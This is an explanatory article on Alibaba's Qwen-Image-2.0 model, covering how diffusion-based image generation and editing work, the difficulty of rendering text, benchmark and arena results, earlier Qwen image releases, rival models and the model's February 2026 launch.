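# Qwen-Image-2.0, Alibaba's model for generating and editing images

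## How image generation and editing models work

Qwen-Image-2.0 is an AI model that creates images from written descriptions and edits existing images according to written instructions. Alibaba's Qwen team, which builds the Qwen family of language and image models, released it on 10 February 2026.

Like most image models of its time, Qwen-Image-2.0 is a latent diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, working on a compressed version of the picture instead of the pixels. It does two jobs, text-to-image generation (T2I) and image editing (TI2I, since both text and an image go in). Both begin with a prompt, the text that the user gives the model.

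### From prompt to picture

Suppose the prompt is "a café window with a chalkboard that reads 'fresh orange juice'". Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the condition encoder. In Qwen-Image-2.0 this is Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures. The image model uses the numbers that Qwen3-VL computes internally for each token, rather than a written reply, to guide all the later steps. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which describes the model's predecessor, gives two reasons for choosing a vision-language model over a plain language model: its training has already linked words to visual content, and it can take a picture as input, which editing requires.

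The model first generates the picture as a latent, a compressed grid of numbers. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels holds more than three million numbers, and most of them describe detail that no viewer would notice. Early diffusion models used computation on that detail too, and training the strongest of them often took hundreds of GPU days, according to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The paper split the work between two networks. An autoencoder learns to shrink and restore images, and the diffusion model learns only in the smaller space. Current models mostly use a variational autoencoder, or VAE. A common VAE reduces height and width eightfold and keeps 16 numbers for each remaining position, so the 1024-pixel image becomes a grid of 128 × 128 × 16, about a twelfth as many numbers.

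For the café window there is no picture to compress yet, so the program fills the latent grid with random noise. The multimodal diffusion transformer, or MMDiT, then removes the noise. A transformer is the kind of network behind language models, in which every token can draw on every other. In the usual design, which *DiTailed* (2026) describes, each square of 2 × 2 latent positions becomes one image token. The network processes the image tokens together with the text tokens, so the word "orange" can affect the patch of the picture where the chalkboard will be. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Doubling an image's width and height therefore gives four times the tokens and sixteen times the computation. Qwen-Image-2.0 compresses its images more than usual to reduce this computation.

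The network learns to remove noise from examples in which somebody has added it. Engineers take the latent x of a real image, draw noise ξ of the same shape, choose a number t between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tξ

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean latent, at t = 1 it is pure noise, and at t = 0.3 it is 70% image and 30% noise. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses this convention, while the 2025 report runs t in the other direction, which changes signs but not the method. As t rises, x_t moves in a straight line from image to noise at a constant velocity, v = ξ − x. The network receives the mixture, t and the signals from the condition encoder, and it learns to predict v. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true velocity. This variant of diffusion is called flow matching. Older diffusion models, including those of Rombach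 and colleagues, predict the noise ξ instead.

If the network predicted v perfectly, one step would be enough, since x = x_t − tv. But at t = 1 the latent is all noise, and many different pictures fit the prompt. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore predicts something close to their average, which is a blur. So the sampler, the program that runs the network, takes only a short step in the predicted direction, then runs the network again on the slightly cleaner latent. The full version of Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps. If they are equal in size, each subtracts a fortieth of the predicted velocity. The early steps mostly settle layout and colour, and the later ones mostly settle fine detail, such as the strokes of the chalk letters. At t = 0 the VAE's decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

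### Guidance

A network trained in this way often follows its prompt too loosely. The standard correction is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the engineers blank out the prompt in a random share of the examples (10% for Qwen-Image-2.0), so that one network learns to predict a velocity both with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the program then computes both predictions and combines them, in the form that *P-Guide* (2026) gives for flow models:

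v_guided = v_without + w(v_with − v_without)

The difference in the brackets is the prompt's effect on the prediction, and the guidance scale w multiplies it. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, while at w = 4 the prompt's effect is four times as large.

The two predictions need two passes through the network, so a sampler with 40 steps makes 80 passes. The condition encoder and the VAE decoder run outside this loop, so the total computation only roughly doubles. Strong guidance also reduces variety. On small ImageNet pictures, Ho and Salimans found that it raised the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images with confidence, from 54 to 260. Over the same range the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, worsened from 1.8 to 26.2, and strongly guided samples tended towards saturated colours. A very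 small amount of guidance improved both measures. Users therefore get pictures that match the prompt well but resemble one another more than real photographs would.

### What changes when the model edits

Suppose the user now wants the window frame in the café picture to be green. The prompt alone no longer describes the result, so the model also needs the source image. The 2025 Qwen-Image processes this image in two ways. The vision-language encoder reads it together with the instruction and supplies its meaning, while the VAE compresses it into a latent that supplies its appearance. The program places the tokens of this clean latent next to the noisy ones, with a marker that tells the two images apart, so the transformer can use the old picture at every step while it denoises the new one. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the encoder's input made the model follow instructions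 better, and the VAE's latent helped it preserve visual detail.

Unlike an image generator, an editor must preserve everything the user did not ask to change. If the user asks for a different hair colour, the face should stay the same, and if they ask for a new pose, the person should still be recognisable. The procedure does not guarantee this, because the model produces an entire new image from noise instead of retouching the old one, so it has to reproduce the unchanged parts along with the changed ones. *SR-Edit* (2026) attributes the small shifts in backgrounds, textures and faces in edited images to this start from noise.

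In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how large the shifts can be. They ran Qwen-Image-Edit, an editing model from 2025, on 1,053 test edits for which people had marked the region to change. They then compared the rest of the picture before and after using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is measured in decibels and is higher when two images are closer. After one edit at 512 × 512 pixels, the surroundings scored 12.1 dB, a typical error of about a quarter of the full brightness range. When they fed outputs back in for further attempts, the score fell to 9.9 dB. Much of this error comes from the low resolution. At 1024 × 1024, which suits the editor better, a subset of the edits scored 22.3 dB, an error of about 8%. PSNR can also overstate the visible change, because a picture that has shifted or zoomed slightly scores badly even if a viewer would call it unchanged.

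A program can paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the marked region, and Jiang and colleagues found that this alone brought the results much closer to the intended pictures. But a person or a program has to mark the region first, and with automatic marking, 48% of edits still altered a nearby face or piece of text that should have been protected.

In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether drift comes from the VAE, which compresses and restores the image in every round of editing, or from the transformer. They instructed editing models to change nothing, ten times in a row, and in two models (FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3) they ran the VAE and the transformer separately. The transformer caused most of the drift in broad features such as tone and style. The VAE affected fine texture more than broad features, and sometimes even kept the colours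 steady. A better VAE alone would therefore not stop the drift.

### Why text is hard to draw

Text rendering means drawing legible, correctly spelled text as part of an image. Diffusion models are poorly suited to it because approximate similarity, which *UltraText Bench* (2026) observes is usually good enough in a picture, may not be enough for text. A leaf with a slightly wrong outline is still recognizable, but the same error may turn one letter into another. The model also has to divide its capacity between the overall composition and many small character patterns, and web images with accurate transcriptions of their text are rarer than images with ordinary captions.

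Some of the damage to small text happens in the VAE, before the transformer plays any part. With eightfold compression, each latent position represents a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, so a letter 10 pixels high is little more than one position tall. *TokBench* (2025) treats 5 × 5 pixels as the minimum needed to represent a character. *Neural Computers* (2026) tested a VAE on images of computer terminals and found that 13-pixel text stayed sharp while 6-pixel text blurred. The usual quality scores remained high in both cases because the plain background dominates them.

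The Qwen team therefore measures how many characters a VAE preserves. For the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, it ran about 3,000 images of dense documents through various VAEs and compared what text-recognition software read in each image before and after. If "orange" on the chalkboard comes back as "orango", the PSNR falls by less than half a decibel, but the character score drops by 16.7% because one of the six letters is wrong. One VAE with sixteenfold compression lost about 85% of the characters. The best VAE with the same compression ratio, one of Alibaba's own, kept about 96% and stored eight times as many numbers at each position.

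Another option is to drop the VAE. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) presents a model that works directly on pixels and credits this design for the model's accuracy on long text, which is about 0.98 in both English and Chinese, compared with about 0.94 for the 2025 Qwen-Image. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from working on pixels.

Chinese text is harder to generate because Chinese has far more characters than the Latin alphabet has letters, and the characters are denser. Each of the 26 Latin letters appears many times in any large collection of images. China's official list of standard characters has 8,105, and many of the rarer ones hardly ever appear in photographs or posters, so a model has few examples to learn from. Each character also fits all its strokes into a square of the same size, and small differences matter. For example,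 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ only in which of two horizontal strokes is longer. Checking the result is hard too. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that one group of developers stopped using a vision-language model as a judge because it failed on rare characters.

Longer text is harder to draw without mistakes. If a model draws each character correctly 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, it gets a sign of 10 characters entirely right about 90% of the time, a passage of 100 about 37% and a page of 300 about 5%. Real models do worse than this, because longer text also means smaller characters and a more complicated layout. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that errors grew more severe as the text got longer, and that two older models often failed at just 64 words, producing unrecognisable characters or unrelated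 images. On a test that asks for two to five separate pieces of English text in one image, leading systems got roughly 83 to 87% of words right, and according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* all of them did worse as the number of pieces rose. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists distorted characters, missing characters and collapsing layouts as the typical failures on long text, and puts this problem first among those the new model should solve.

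### Blind votes and Elo scores

Software can check the spelling in an image against the prompt, but there is no answer key for whether a picture is good, so developers use votes. On a blind comparison site, a voter sees two images that different models made from the same prompt and picks the better one without seeing the models' names. When Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-2.0, it cited AI Arena, a comparison site it runs. The technical report cites LMArena, which is independent.

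The sites convert the votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If Δ is the score of model A minus the score of model B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

If one model leads another by 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and P is 1/1.56, or 0.64, so voters should prefer the leader in 64 comparisons out of 100. In the classic version, the winner of each vote takes points from the loser, and takes more if the formula gave it a low chance of winning. Some sites instead fit all the scores to all the votes at once. With either method, only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a score from one site is a poor guide to a score from another, because the prompts, voters and rival models differ.

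The choice of prompts can greatly affect a model's score. For its comparison on AI Arena in 2025, the Qwen team wrote about 5,000 prompts, invited more than 200 evaluators and gathered at least 10,000 comparisons for each model. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the team left out prompts with Chinese text because most of the rival systems could not draw it reliably. This was fair to the rivals, but the scores therefore did not measure how well the models drew Chinese text, the skill Alibaba promoted most. Voters may also choose between posters without reading every line, so a model can earn a high Elo score and still misspell the small print.

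## Separate models for generation and editing, August 2025 to January 2026

Alibaba released its first Qwen image model, Qwen-Image, on 4 August 2025. Its diffusion transformer has 20 billion parameters, almost three times as many as Qwen-Image-2.0's. Anyone could download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. In a launch-day blog post, *Qwen-Image*, Willison (2025) quoted the Qwen team as saying that it had opened only the text-to-image model and planned to release an editing model later. The team developed generation and editing separately for the next six months.

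### The design of Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image consists of a 7-billion-parameter condition encoder (Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL), a small VAE and an MMDiT with 60 layers. The team froze the encoder's weights and trained the MMDiT to use the encoder's output.

The software inserts a fixed instruction before each prompt. For generation, the instruction is to describe the image in detail, including the colour, number, shape and position of the objects and any text. For editing, it is to describe the input picture and then explain how the user's request should change it. These instructions only affect the numbers that the MMDiT takes from Qwen2.5-VL's last layer.

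The VAE came from Wan 2.1, an Alibaba video model, because the team wanted to be able to extend the network to video later. The team froze the encoder and retrained only the decoder, on documents, slides, posters and synthetic paragraphs. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the PSNR on small images full of text rose from 26.8 to 36.6 dB, which cuts the typical error to about a third. The best rival VAE in the comparison reached 32.8 dB. Since the encoder had not changed, the latents must already have contained much of the detail that the old decoder lost.

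The MMDiT has separate weights for text tokens and image tokens. When the model edits, Qwen2.5-VL's representation of the source picture joins the text tokens, and the VAE's latent joins the image tokens. The importance of each input depends on the edit. Showing a toy from behind changes nearly every pixel, so the model mainly needs information from Qwen2.5-VL about what the toy is. If the edit adds a signboard to a street, nearly every pixel should stay the same, and the latent supplies them. Qwen calls the first kind semantic editing and the second appearance editing in its description of the later editing model.

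The team trained the MMDiT to generate images, edit them and reconstruct an input image. It says this mixture aligned the encoder's representation of images with the MMDiT's. The team also reports observing benefits from the dual encoding, but the technical report has no scores for a model that lacks one of the two inputs.

### MSRoPE

A transformer has to be given the position of each token. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of a token's vector by angles proportional to its position. When the network compares two tokens, the effect of the rotation depends only on how far apart they are. For images, some parts of the vector encode the row and others the column. Words have no row or column, so the designers of an image model must decide where in the grid to put them.

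Qwen-Image's scheme, Multimodal Scalable RoPE or MSRoPE, numbers the image from its centre and places the text on the diagonal beyond its corner. Take a tiny image of 4 × 4 tokens and suppose that the prompt consists of three tokens, "fresh", "orange" and "juice":

| Row \ column | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | image | image | image | image | | | |
| −1 | image | image | image | image | | | |
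| 0 | image | image | image | image | | | |
| 1 | image | image | image | image | | | |
| 2 | | | | | fresh | | |
| 3 | | | | | | orange | |
| 4 | | | | | | | juice |

"Fresh" and "juice" are two rows and two columns apart, and both distances match the words' distance in the sentence. No word shares a row or column with any part of the image. Seedream 3.0, an image model from ByteDance, also numbers the image from the centre but puts the text in a single row. In this example the words would follow the image in row 0, at columns 2, 3 and 4. The Qwen team argues that this makes it harder for the network to tell text tokens from image tokens in that row.

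Numbering from the centre is meant to help with changes of resolution. If the image grows to 6 × 6 tokens, its rows and columns run from −3 to 2, and the 16 tokens in the middle keep their old positions. For editing, MSRoPE adds a third coordinate, the frame, which has one value for the new image and another for the source.

The technical report compares these schemes in a diagram but not in a training experiment. The later *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, also describes giving each text token the same number in both coordinates. Meituan's team left out the centring because its model adapted to new resolutions without it.

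### How the model learned to draw text

The training data consisted of billions of captioned images. About 55% showed nature, objects and general scenes, 27% design work such as posters and slides, and 13% people. The remaining 5% were images of text that ordinary software had drawn with fonts. The team excluded pictures made by other AI models, since distorted lettering in them could teach the model the same mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL wrote many of the captions and copied any visible text into them in quotation marks.

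Training began with images of about 256 × 256 pixels and little text, so that the model first learned what things look like. The team then added images with text, moving from simple words to whole paragraphs, while raising the resolution to 640 and finally 1328 pixels. To keep the mixture balanced, it sorted the images into those with English text, Chinese text, text in other languages and no text. It also removed images with very dense or very small text, which are hard to caption correctly.

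The synthetic text gave the model practice with characters that seldom appear in real pictures. The simplest examples showed a paragraph on a plain background. If the font lacked any of its characters, the software discarded the whole paragraph. Other examples showed text on paper or wooden boards in a photograph. For the most complex examples, a program replaced the text in slide templates and mock-ups of app screens but kept the layout. These taught the model to follow instructions about position, font and colour.

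The team then trained the model further on selected images and on human preferences. Annotators saw several pictures for one prompt and marked the best and the worst. A final round of reinforcement learning, in which another model scored the outputs, raised the GenEval score from 0.87 to 0.91. GenEval tests whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and place.

### Results in August 2025

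The technical report compares Qwen-Image with GPT Image 1 from OpenAI and with Seedream 3.0, neither of which has open weights. Higher is better throughout:

| Test | Qwen-Image | GPT Image 1 | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChineseWord, level 1 (3,500 characters) | 97.3% | 68.4% | 53.5% |
| ChineseWord, level 2 (3,000 characters) | 40.5% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| ChineseWord, level 3 (1,605 characters) | 6.5% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
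| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.946 | 0.619 | 0.878 |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.896 |
| CVTG-2K, English words correct | 82.9% | 85.7% | 59.2% |

ChineseWord is the Qwen team's own test. The model draws one character per prompt, and the levels follow the official character list, from common to rare. Qwen-Image had a large lead on common characters but drew only 58% of the whole list correctly. Everyday text consists mostly of level 1 characters, so the model would usually draw a shop sign correctly but might get an unusual surname or a line of classical poetry wrong. In English, GPT Image 1 was slightly better on both tests.

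The team tested editing on GEdit-Bench, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rates the results from 0 to 10. With English instructions, Qwen-Image scored 7.56 and GPT Image 1 scored 7.53, a difference too small to rank them. Qwen-Image led by 7.52 to 7.30 with Chinese instructions, and by 4.27 to 4.20 on ImgEdit, which uses a scale from 1 to 5. These results came from a version that the team had trained further for editing, so nobody could reproduce them with the weights released on 4 August.

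In blind votes on AI Arena, Qwen-Image came third of six models and was the only one with open weights. It was 30 Elo points behind a preview of Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, so by the Elo formula voters would prefer Imagen in about 54% of comparisons.

### The editing models

Alibaba then released the weights of its editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, on 18 August 2025. Like the generation model, it had 20 billion parameters. It could add, delete or change Chinese and English text in a picture while keeping the original font, size and style. The launch announcement contained no benchmark scores, as The Decoder noted in *Alibaba upgrades its Qwen image model with visual and semantic image editing*.

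In one demonstration, the team used Qwen-Image-Edit to correct a calligraphic version of the *Orchid Pavilion Preface*, a famous fourth-century Chinese text, which Qwen-Image had generated with several wrong characters. They drew boxes around the wrong characters and told Qwen-Image-Edit what each should be. It drew 稽, a rare character, with 日 instead of 旨 in the lower right corner, so the team put a box around that component alone. After several rounds the whole text was correct, but somebody had to know the right characters and check every attempt.

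Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, named for the year and month of its release, came out on 22 September. According to the notes to its code (Qwen, 2025), the team trained it further on images joined together so that it could combine pictures, for example a person from one and a product from another. It worked best with one to three pictures. It also preserved faces and products better and could change the font, colour or material of lettering. Users could now guide an edit with a depth map, an outline or a stick figure of the desired pose, which had required ControlNet, a separate add-on network.

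The next version, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, came out on 23 December, although its number suggests November 2025. Alibaba Cloud said it reduced drift and could merge two separate portraits into a group photo. The team also built in the effects of several popular LoRAs (small sets of extra weights that users add to adapt a model), including control over lighting and new camera angles. The version also added features for industrial design, such as drawing construction lines over a component or replacing its material.

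Alibaba illustrated these improvements with examples but gave no measure of drift. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used all three Qwen editors and four other models to make about 180,000 edited images, and built training data from them for an automatic judge of consistency. The paper still described unwanted changes as a fundamental weakness of current editing models.

### Qwen-Image-Layered

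On 19 December, four days before Edit-2511, the team released a model that addressed drift differently. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) argues that drift is hard to avoid as long as a picture is a single flat layer. The model splits the picture into transparent layers, like those in Photoshop, so that a user can move or recolour one without changing the rest.

Every pixel of a layer has a colour and an opacity α between 0 and 1. Software stacks the layers from the bottom up, and after layer i the visible colour is

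C_i = α_i × colour_i + (1 − α_i) × C_(i−1)

A half-transparent red label (α = 0.5) contributes half of the final colour, and whatever lies beneath it contributes the other half. The model has to infer the layers from the final colours, including parts of the background hidden in the picture. Many different stacks of layers can produce the same picture, so the model must also learn which ones a designer would find useful.

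To adapt Qwen-Image to this task, the team gave the VAE a fourth channel for opacity and set the initial weights so that the network at first treated every picture as fully opaque. They also added a layer coordinate to MSRoPE, with the value −1 for the input picture. They trained the model in three stages, first to generate single transparent images from text, then to generate several layers from text, and finally to generate the layers of a given picture. The examples for the last two stages came from real Photoshop files, with at most 20 layers each.

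Zhang and colleagues trained their model further on the training set of Crello, a collection of graphic designs, before testing it on Crello. The predicted opacity overlapped with the true opacity by 0.87, where 1 is perfect. LayerD, an earlier method that peels off one layer at a time, scored 0.75. When up to five neighbouring layers could be merged, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.92 and 0.87. Without the gradual training the score fell to 0.65, and without the new VAE and the layer coordinate as well, it fell to 0.37.

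After the split, editing one layer leaves the others unchanged. The layers may still not reproduce the original picture exactly, because the model generates them and the VAE adds a small error. In the paper's examples, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 had difficulty moving and resizing objects, but it worked from a written instruction, while a person edited the layers manually. *Editing Images into Reusable Layers via Compositional Edit-Prior Distillation* (2026) later proposed a model that carries out a written instruction and produces the layers together.

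### Qwen-Image-2512

Alibaba released the only major update to the generation model, Qwen-Image-2512, on 31 December 2025. In Alibaba Cloud's examples, the August model gives old people smooth, artificial faces and blurs strands of hair together, while the new one draws wrinkles and separate hairs. It also draws animal fur, water and leaves in finer detail. Alibaba reported more accurate text and better layouts, with slides and a twelve-panel poster as examples, but published no new scores on the text tests from August.

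The model ranked fourth overall and first among open-weight models in more than 10,000 blind tests on AI Arena, according to Alibaba's figures in The Decoder's *Alibaba's new open Qwen image model aims for more natural looking results*. Its open rivals included Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0 and FLUX.2 from the German company Black Forest Labs. The drop from third place in August does not mean that the model had become worse, because the competition had changed.

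### What two sets of weights cost

A user who wanted to make a poster and then correct one word on it needed two large models. The August download of Qwen-Image was 54 GB by Willison's figure, and Qwen's files for Qwen-Image-Edit are 57.7 GB, so together they took up more than 110 GB. Much of this was duplicated, since both downloads include Qwen2.5-VL and a VAE.

Memory was a harder limit, because a 20-billion-parameter transformer needs about 40 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than most consumer graphics cards have. Keeping both transformers loaded would take 80 GB, and otherwise users had to swap them whenever the task changed. Users could shrink the weights by storing them less precisely. *Qwen-Image-2512 GGUF (ShapeLearn Quantized)*, a set of compressed versions, reduces the generator to between 7.8 and 16.9 GB, with another 5 GB or so for the encoder and VAE. Other software loads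 the model one layer at a time and needs only 4 GB of graphics memory, but runs more slowly.

Developers also had to maintain more code. The official examples use one software pipeline for Qwen-Image, another for Qwen-Image-Edit and a third for Edit-2509. The team recommended rewriting user requests into detailed prompts and warned that edits could become unstable without this step. It supplied one prompt enhancer for generation and another for editing, and both relied on larger Qwen models that Alibaba hosts. Developers who ran the open weights locally therefore still needed an online service to follow the recommended procedure.

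Improvements to one model did not automatically reach the other. For example, the generator gained more natural skin and hair with Qwen-Image-2512, a week after the last editing update. However, separate weights let the team release a new editor without risk of making the generator worse. Meituan's engineers gave another reason for the split. They believed that final training on attractive pictures narrows a model and makes new tasks harder to learn, so they started their editing model from a half-finished generator. They also kept generation examples in the editor's training to preserve its ability to generate images.

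### Smaller rivals

Meituan released LongCat-Image in December 2025. Its diffusion transformer has 6 billion parameters, which take up about 12 GB at two bytes each. In its report, Meituan argues that the growth of image models from 0.6 billion parameters to Qwen-Image's 20 billion and HunyuanImage-3.0's 80 billion raised costs without the expected jump in quality. LongCat-Image ranked slightly behind Qwen-Image on DPG-Bench, which tests long and detailed prompts. Comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of size, since their data and training also differ.

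Meituan's LongCat-Image uses the same encoder as Qwen-Image, Qwen2.5-VL, but splits any text in quotation marks into single characters. A language model normally receives a common word as one token, so an image model has to memorise how to spell it. The team generated more than 10 million synthetic text images and tracked the accuracy of each character during training, so that characters with many errors appeared more often than those the model already rendered accurately. The plain backgrounds of the synthetic images made the model's pictures less attractive, so the team removed these images before the end of the first training phase. Meituan reported that the model could render more of the characters in the Chinese dictionary than the leading open and commercial systems.

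The encoder also serves as LongCat-Image's prompt enhancer, which avoids the online service that Alibaba recommended. But generation and editing still required separate weights.

GLM-Image, released in January 2026 by the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), generates and edits images with one set of weights. Its 16 billion parameters are split between two parts. A 9-billion-parameter model first generates image tokens one after another, as a language model generates words, to determine the content and layout. A 7-billion-parameter diffusion decoder then produces the detailed picture. The advertised sizes of LongCat-Image and Qwen-Image exclude the encoder that both use. With it, Qwen-Image has about 27 billion parameters and Meituan's LongCat-Image has about 13 billion rather than the advertised 6 billion, which makes LongCat-Image closer in size to GLM-Image. Alibaba merged its own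 generation and editing lines a month later, in Qwen-Image-2.0.

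## The launch of Qwen-Image-2.0 in February 2026

The Qwen team announced Qwen-Image-2.0 on 10 February 2026, in a post titled "Professional infographics, exquisite photorealism". The new model merged the team's two lines of development, so one set of weights could both generate and edit pictures. Its diffusion transformer had 7 billion parameters (not counting the condition encoder), about a third as many as its predecessor's. The team attributed the smaller size to the months it had spent on the merger, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy*.

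The model directly generates images of 2048 × 2048 pixels, instead of making smaller ones for other software to enlarge. That is about 2.4 times as many pixels as in the largest images the team used to train the first Qwen-Image. The added resolution matters most for small print. A letter that takes up 1% of the image's height is now 20 pixels tall, up from 13.

Prompts can be up to 1,000 tokens long, which inference.sh's *Qwen-Image-2.0* describes as enough to fill a page. The company sells access to the model, and its account closely follows Alibaba's. The prompt has to include both the words that should appear in the picture and a description of the design, so a dense slide can use up much of the limit.

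Alibaba did not publish a technical paper with the launch. The evidence of the model's quality in February consisted of example pictures and blind votes on Alibaba's AI Arena, where it ranked third for generation and second for editing.

### Five claims about text

Alibaba summed up the model's text rendering in five Chinese characters: 准 (precision), 多 (complexity, literally "many"), 美 (aesthetics), 真 (realism) and 齐 (alignment). Alibaba chose the examples for each itself, so they show that the model can make such pictures but not how many attempts were needed.

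The example for precision was a presentation slide on the history of Qwen-Image, with a timeline, dates and project names. According to BestHub's *AI‑Assisted Design Breakthrough*, a summary of a Chinese article about the launch, the slide also contained smaller pictures that illustrated editing, including a dog with and without a hat. Such a slide is harder to generate than one with only text, because the dog has to look like the same animal in both pictures. The Decoder judged all the text on the slide correct. Alibaba Cloud had already used a slide about Qwen-Image's development six weeks earlier, to demonstrate Qwen-Image-2512.

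To demonstrate complexity, the team generated an infographic about an A/B test, in which a company shows different customers two versions of something and compares the results. Its three columns contain an overview of the test, a flowchart of the statistical analysis and tables of the effect on the business. The prompt specified the revenue figures, confidence intervals, arrows and label positions, so the model had to copy and arrange a lot of material but didn't have to calculate any of the numbers.

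One of the launch pictures, a bilingual travel poster, began as a short request for a hand-drawn poster about a two-day Zen tour of Hangzhou. A language model expanded the request into a full design brief before Qwen-Image-2.0 drew the poster, so the language model presumably wrote the itinerary and most of the wording. Press accounts don't describe this step for any other launch picture, although some readers suspected that a language model had written other long prompts too.

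Dogra (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0 is Here*, asked for a cricket infographic on four national teams and left the model to supply each team's recent results, its star player and why that player mattered. The poster looked clean and professional, but the information was wrong and one of the cricketers was holding a tennis racket. Dogra called these inaccuracies trivial and noted that further edits could fix them. A reader who doesn't follow cricket would spot the racket but might not notice a false statistic. The model can't look facts up, since even the higher-tier version doesn't support web search, according to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-image-2.0-pro*. Anyone who needs correct figures has to put them in the prompt, as Alibaba did for its A/B test.

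The examples for aesthetics were mostly calligraphy. One is an ink painting of a boat on shallow water, with willows and a crescent moon. The complete text of a poem by the Song dynasty writer Liu Yong runs in vertical columns through the empty part of the picture, as in a traditional painting. Another imitates the thin, sharp strokes of Slender Gold, the script of Emperor Huizong, who ruled in the early twelfth century. PixVerse's *Qwen-Image-2.0* also lists running script, in which the strokes flow into each other, and small regular script. The team used small regular script for the *Orchid Pavilion Preface* and said that a handful of characters were wrong.

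One reader of the announcement noticed that the model had used horizontal punctuation marks in vertical Chinese text, which has its own marks. Checking only the characters would miss this mistake. Classical calligraphy normally has no punctuation at all, so someone who knows the tradition would immediately see that something was wrong.

Alibaba uses "realism" to mean that text looks like part of the object it is on. The team showed an office with handwritten notes on a smudged glass whiteboard that reflected a window. A person in the room wore a T-shirt with a Qwen-Image logo that stretched with the fabric, and there were magazine covers in the background. A film poster combined photorealistic figures with a title, a tagline and a block of credits. These pictures require the model to spell correctly while also bending and lighting the letters correctly.

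Alibaba demonstrated alignment, or keeping many small elements in order, with a calendar for February 2026. Each date had its own cell with the traditional lunar date underneath, and the Spring Festival was marked on the right days. Alibaba also showed an infographic about a management method and a comic with four rows of six panels and dialogue centred in the speech bubbles.

The 24-panel comic is the only demonstration that an outsider is known to have tried with different content. On launch day, a user entered Alibaba's prompt in Qwen Chat, the company's chatbot, and got the picture from the announcement. When the user changed the content, some attempts had five panels in a row instead of six, others had only three by the third row, and Chinese dialogue sometimes replaced the English. This is a single report without a count of attempts, but it suggests that the published prompt worked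 better than similar ones would. Everypixel Journal's *Qwen Image 2.0* also lists sensitivity to wording as a weakness, down to the order of adjectives and the placement of commas.

### Photorealism

Alibaba also promised finer detail in pictures without text. Its best-known example is a summer forest for which the prompt specified 23 shades of green, with different textures for waxy leaves, velvety moss, bark and haze. The moss and leaves in Alibaba's picture look realistic, but viewers can't check the number of shades, because any photograph of a forest contains thousands of slightly different greens and there is no agreed way to divide them into 23.

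A stranger example shows a horse with its forelegs on the back of a man in a push-up position. "A horse riding a man" is a familiar test for image models, because many older ones put the man on top, as in nearly all the pictures in their training data. The prompt that Alibaba published makes the test easier by describing where the horse's legs press and how the man supports himself on his palms and toes, without mentioning riding. The picture therefore shows that the model can follow a long description of an unusual pose, but not that it would have produced the right image from the short phrase.

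The picture of the horse also distracted from the launch. Its prompt specified a white man, while the people in the other demonstrations looked East Asian, and some viewers found the choice insulting. Others linked the picture to a Chinese internet joke and to the Year of the Horse, which was about to begin.

Developers who discussed the launch online that day disagreed about how real the model's photorealistic images looked. Several complained that everything was too crisp, with weak shadows and little of the blur a camera produces in front of and behind its subject. One replied that the backgrounds in all the photorealistic examples were blurred, but subtly. Another still preferred Google's Nano Banana Pro for realism. A third was impressed by how well Qwen-Image-2.0 followed complicated prompts and thought it was not far behind OpenAI and Google.

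Dogra was more enthusiastic. After the cricket poster, Dogra tried an extreme close-up of human skin and a mountain valley in the style of an oil painting, and doubted that anyone would recognise the close-up as AI-generated. The sample was small, with one published picture for each of three prompts, and two of the prompts required no text. Dogra and Everypixel Journal also wrongly reported that the model ranked first on AI Arena.

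### Editing with the same weights

Alibaba again chose its own examples to demonstrate editing. In one, the model writes a classical poem on a user's landscape photograph, in a suitable style and where there is enough room. In another, it turns a portrait into a grid of nine pictures of the same person in different poses. It also merges two portraits into one group photo, which requires matching their light and perspective. In what Alibaba calls cross-dimensional editing, the model adds cartoon characters to a photograph of a city street, at the right size and with shadows.

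Some of this was already available, such as the merging of two portraits in Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Qwen-Image-2.0 added the ability to generate a picture and then edit it without loading a second model. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* later argued that few existing systems could do both without switching between pipelines. Using one model was a practical advantage for developers who had maintained separate code for Alibaba's generator and editors, regardless of the quality of the pictures.

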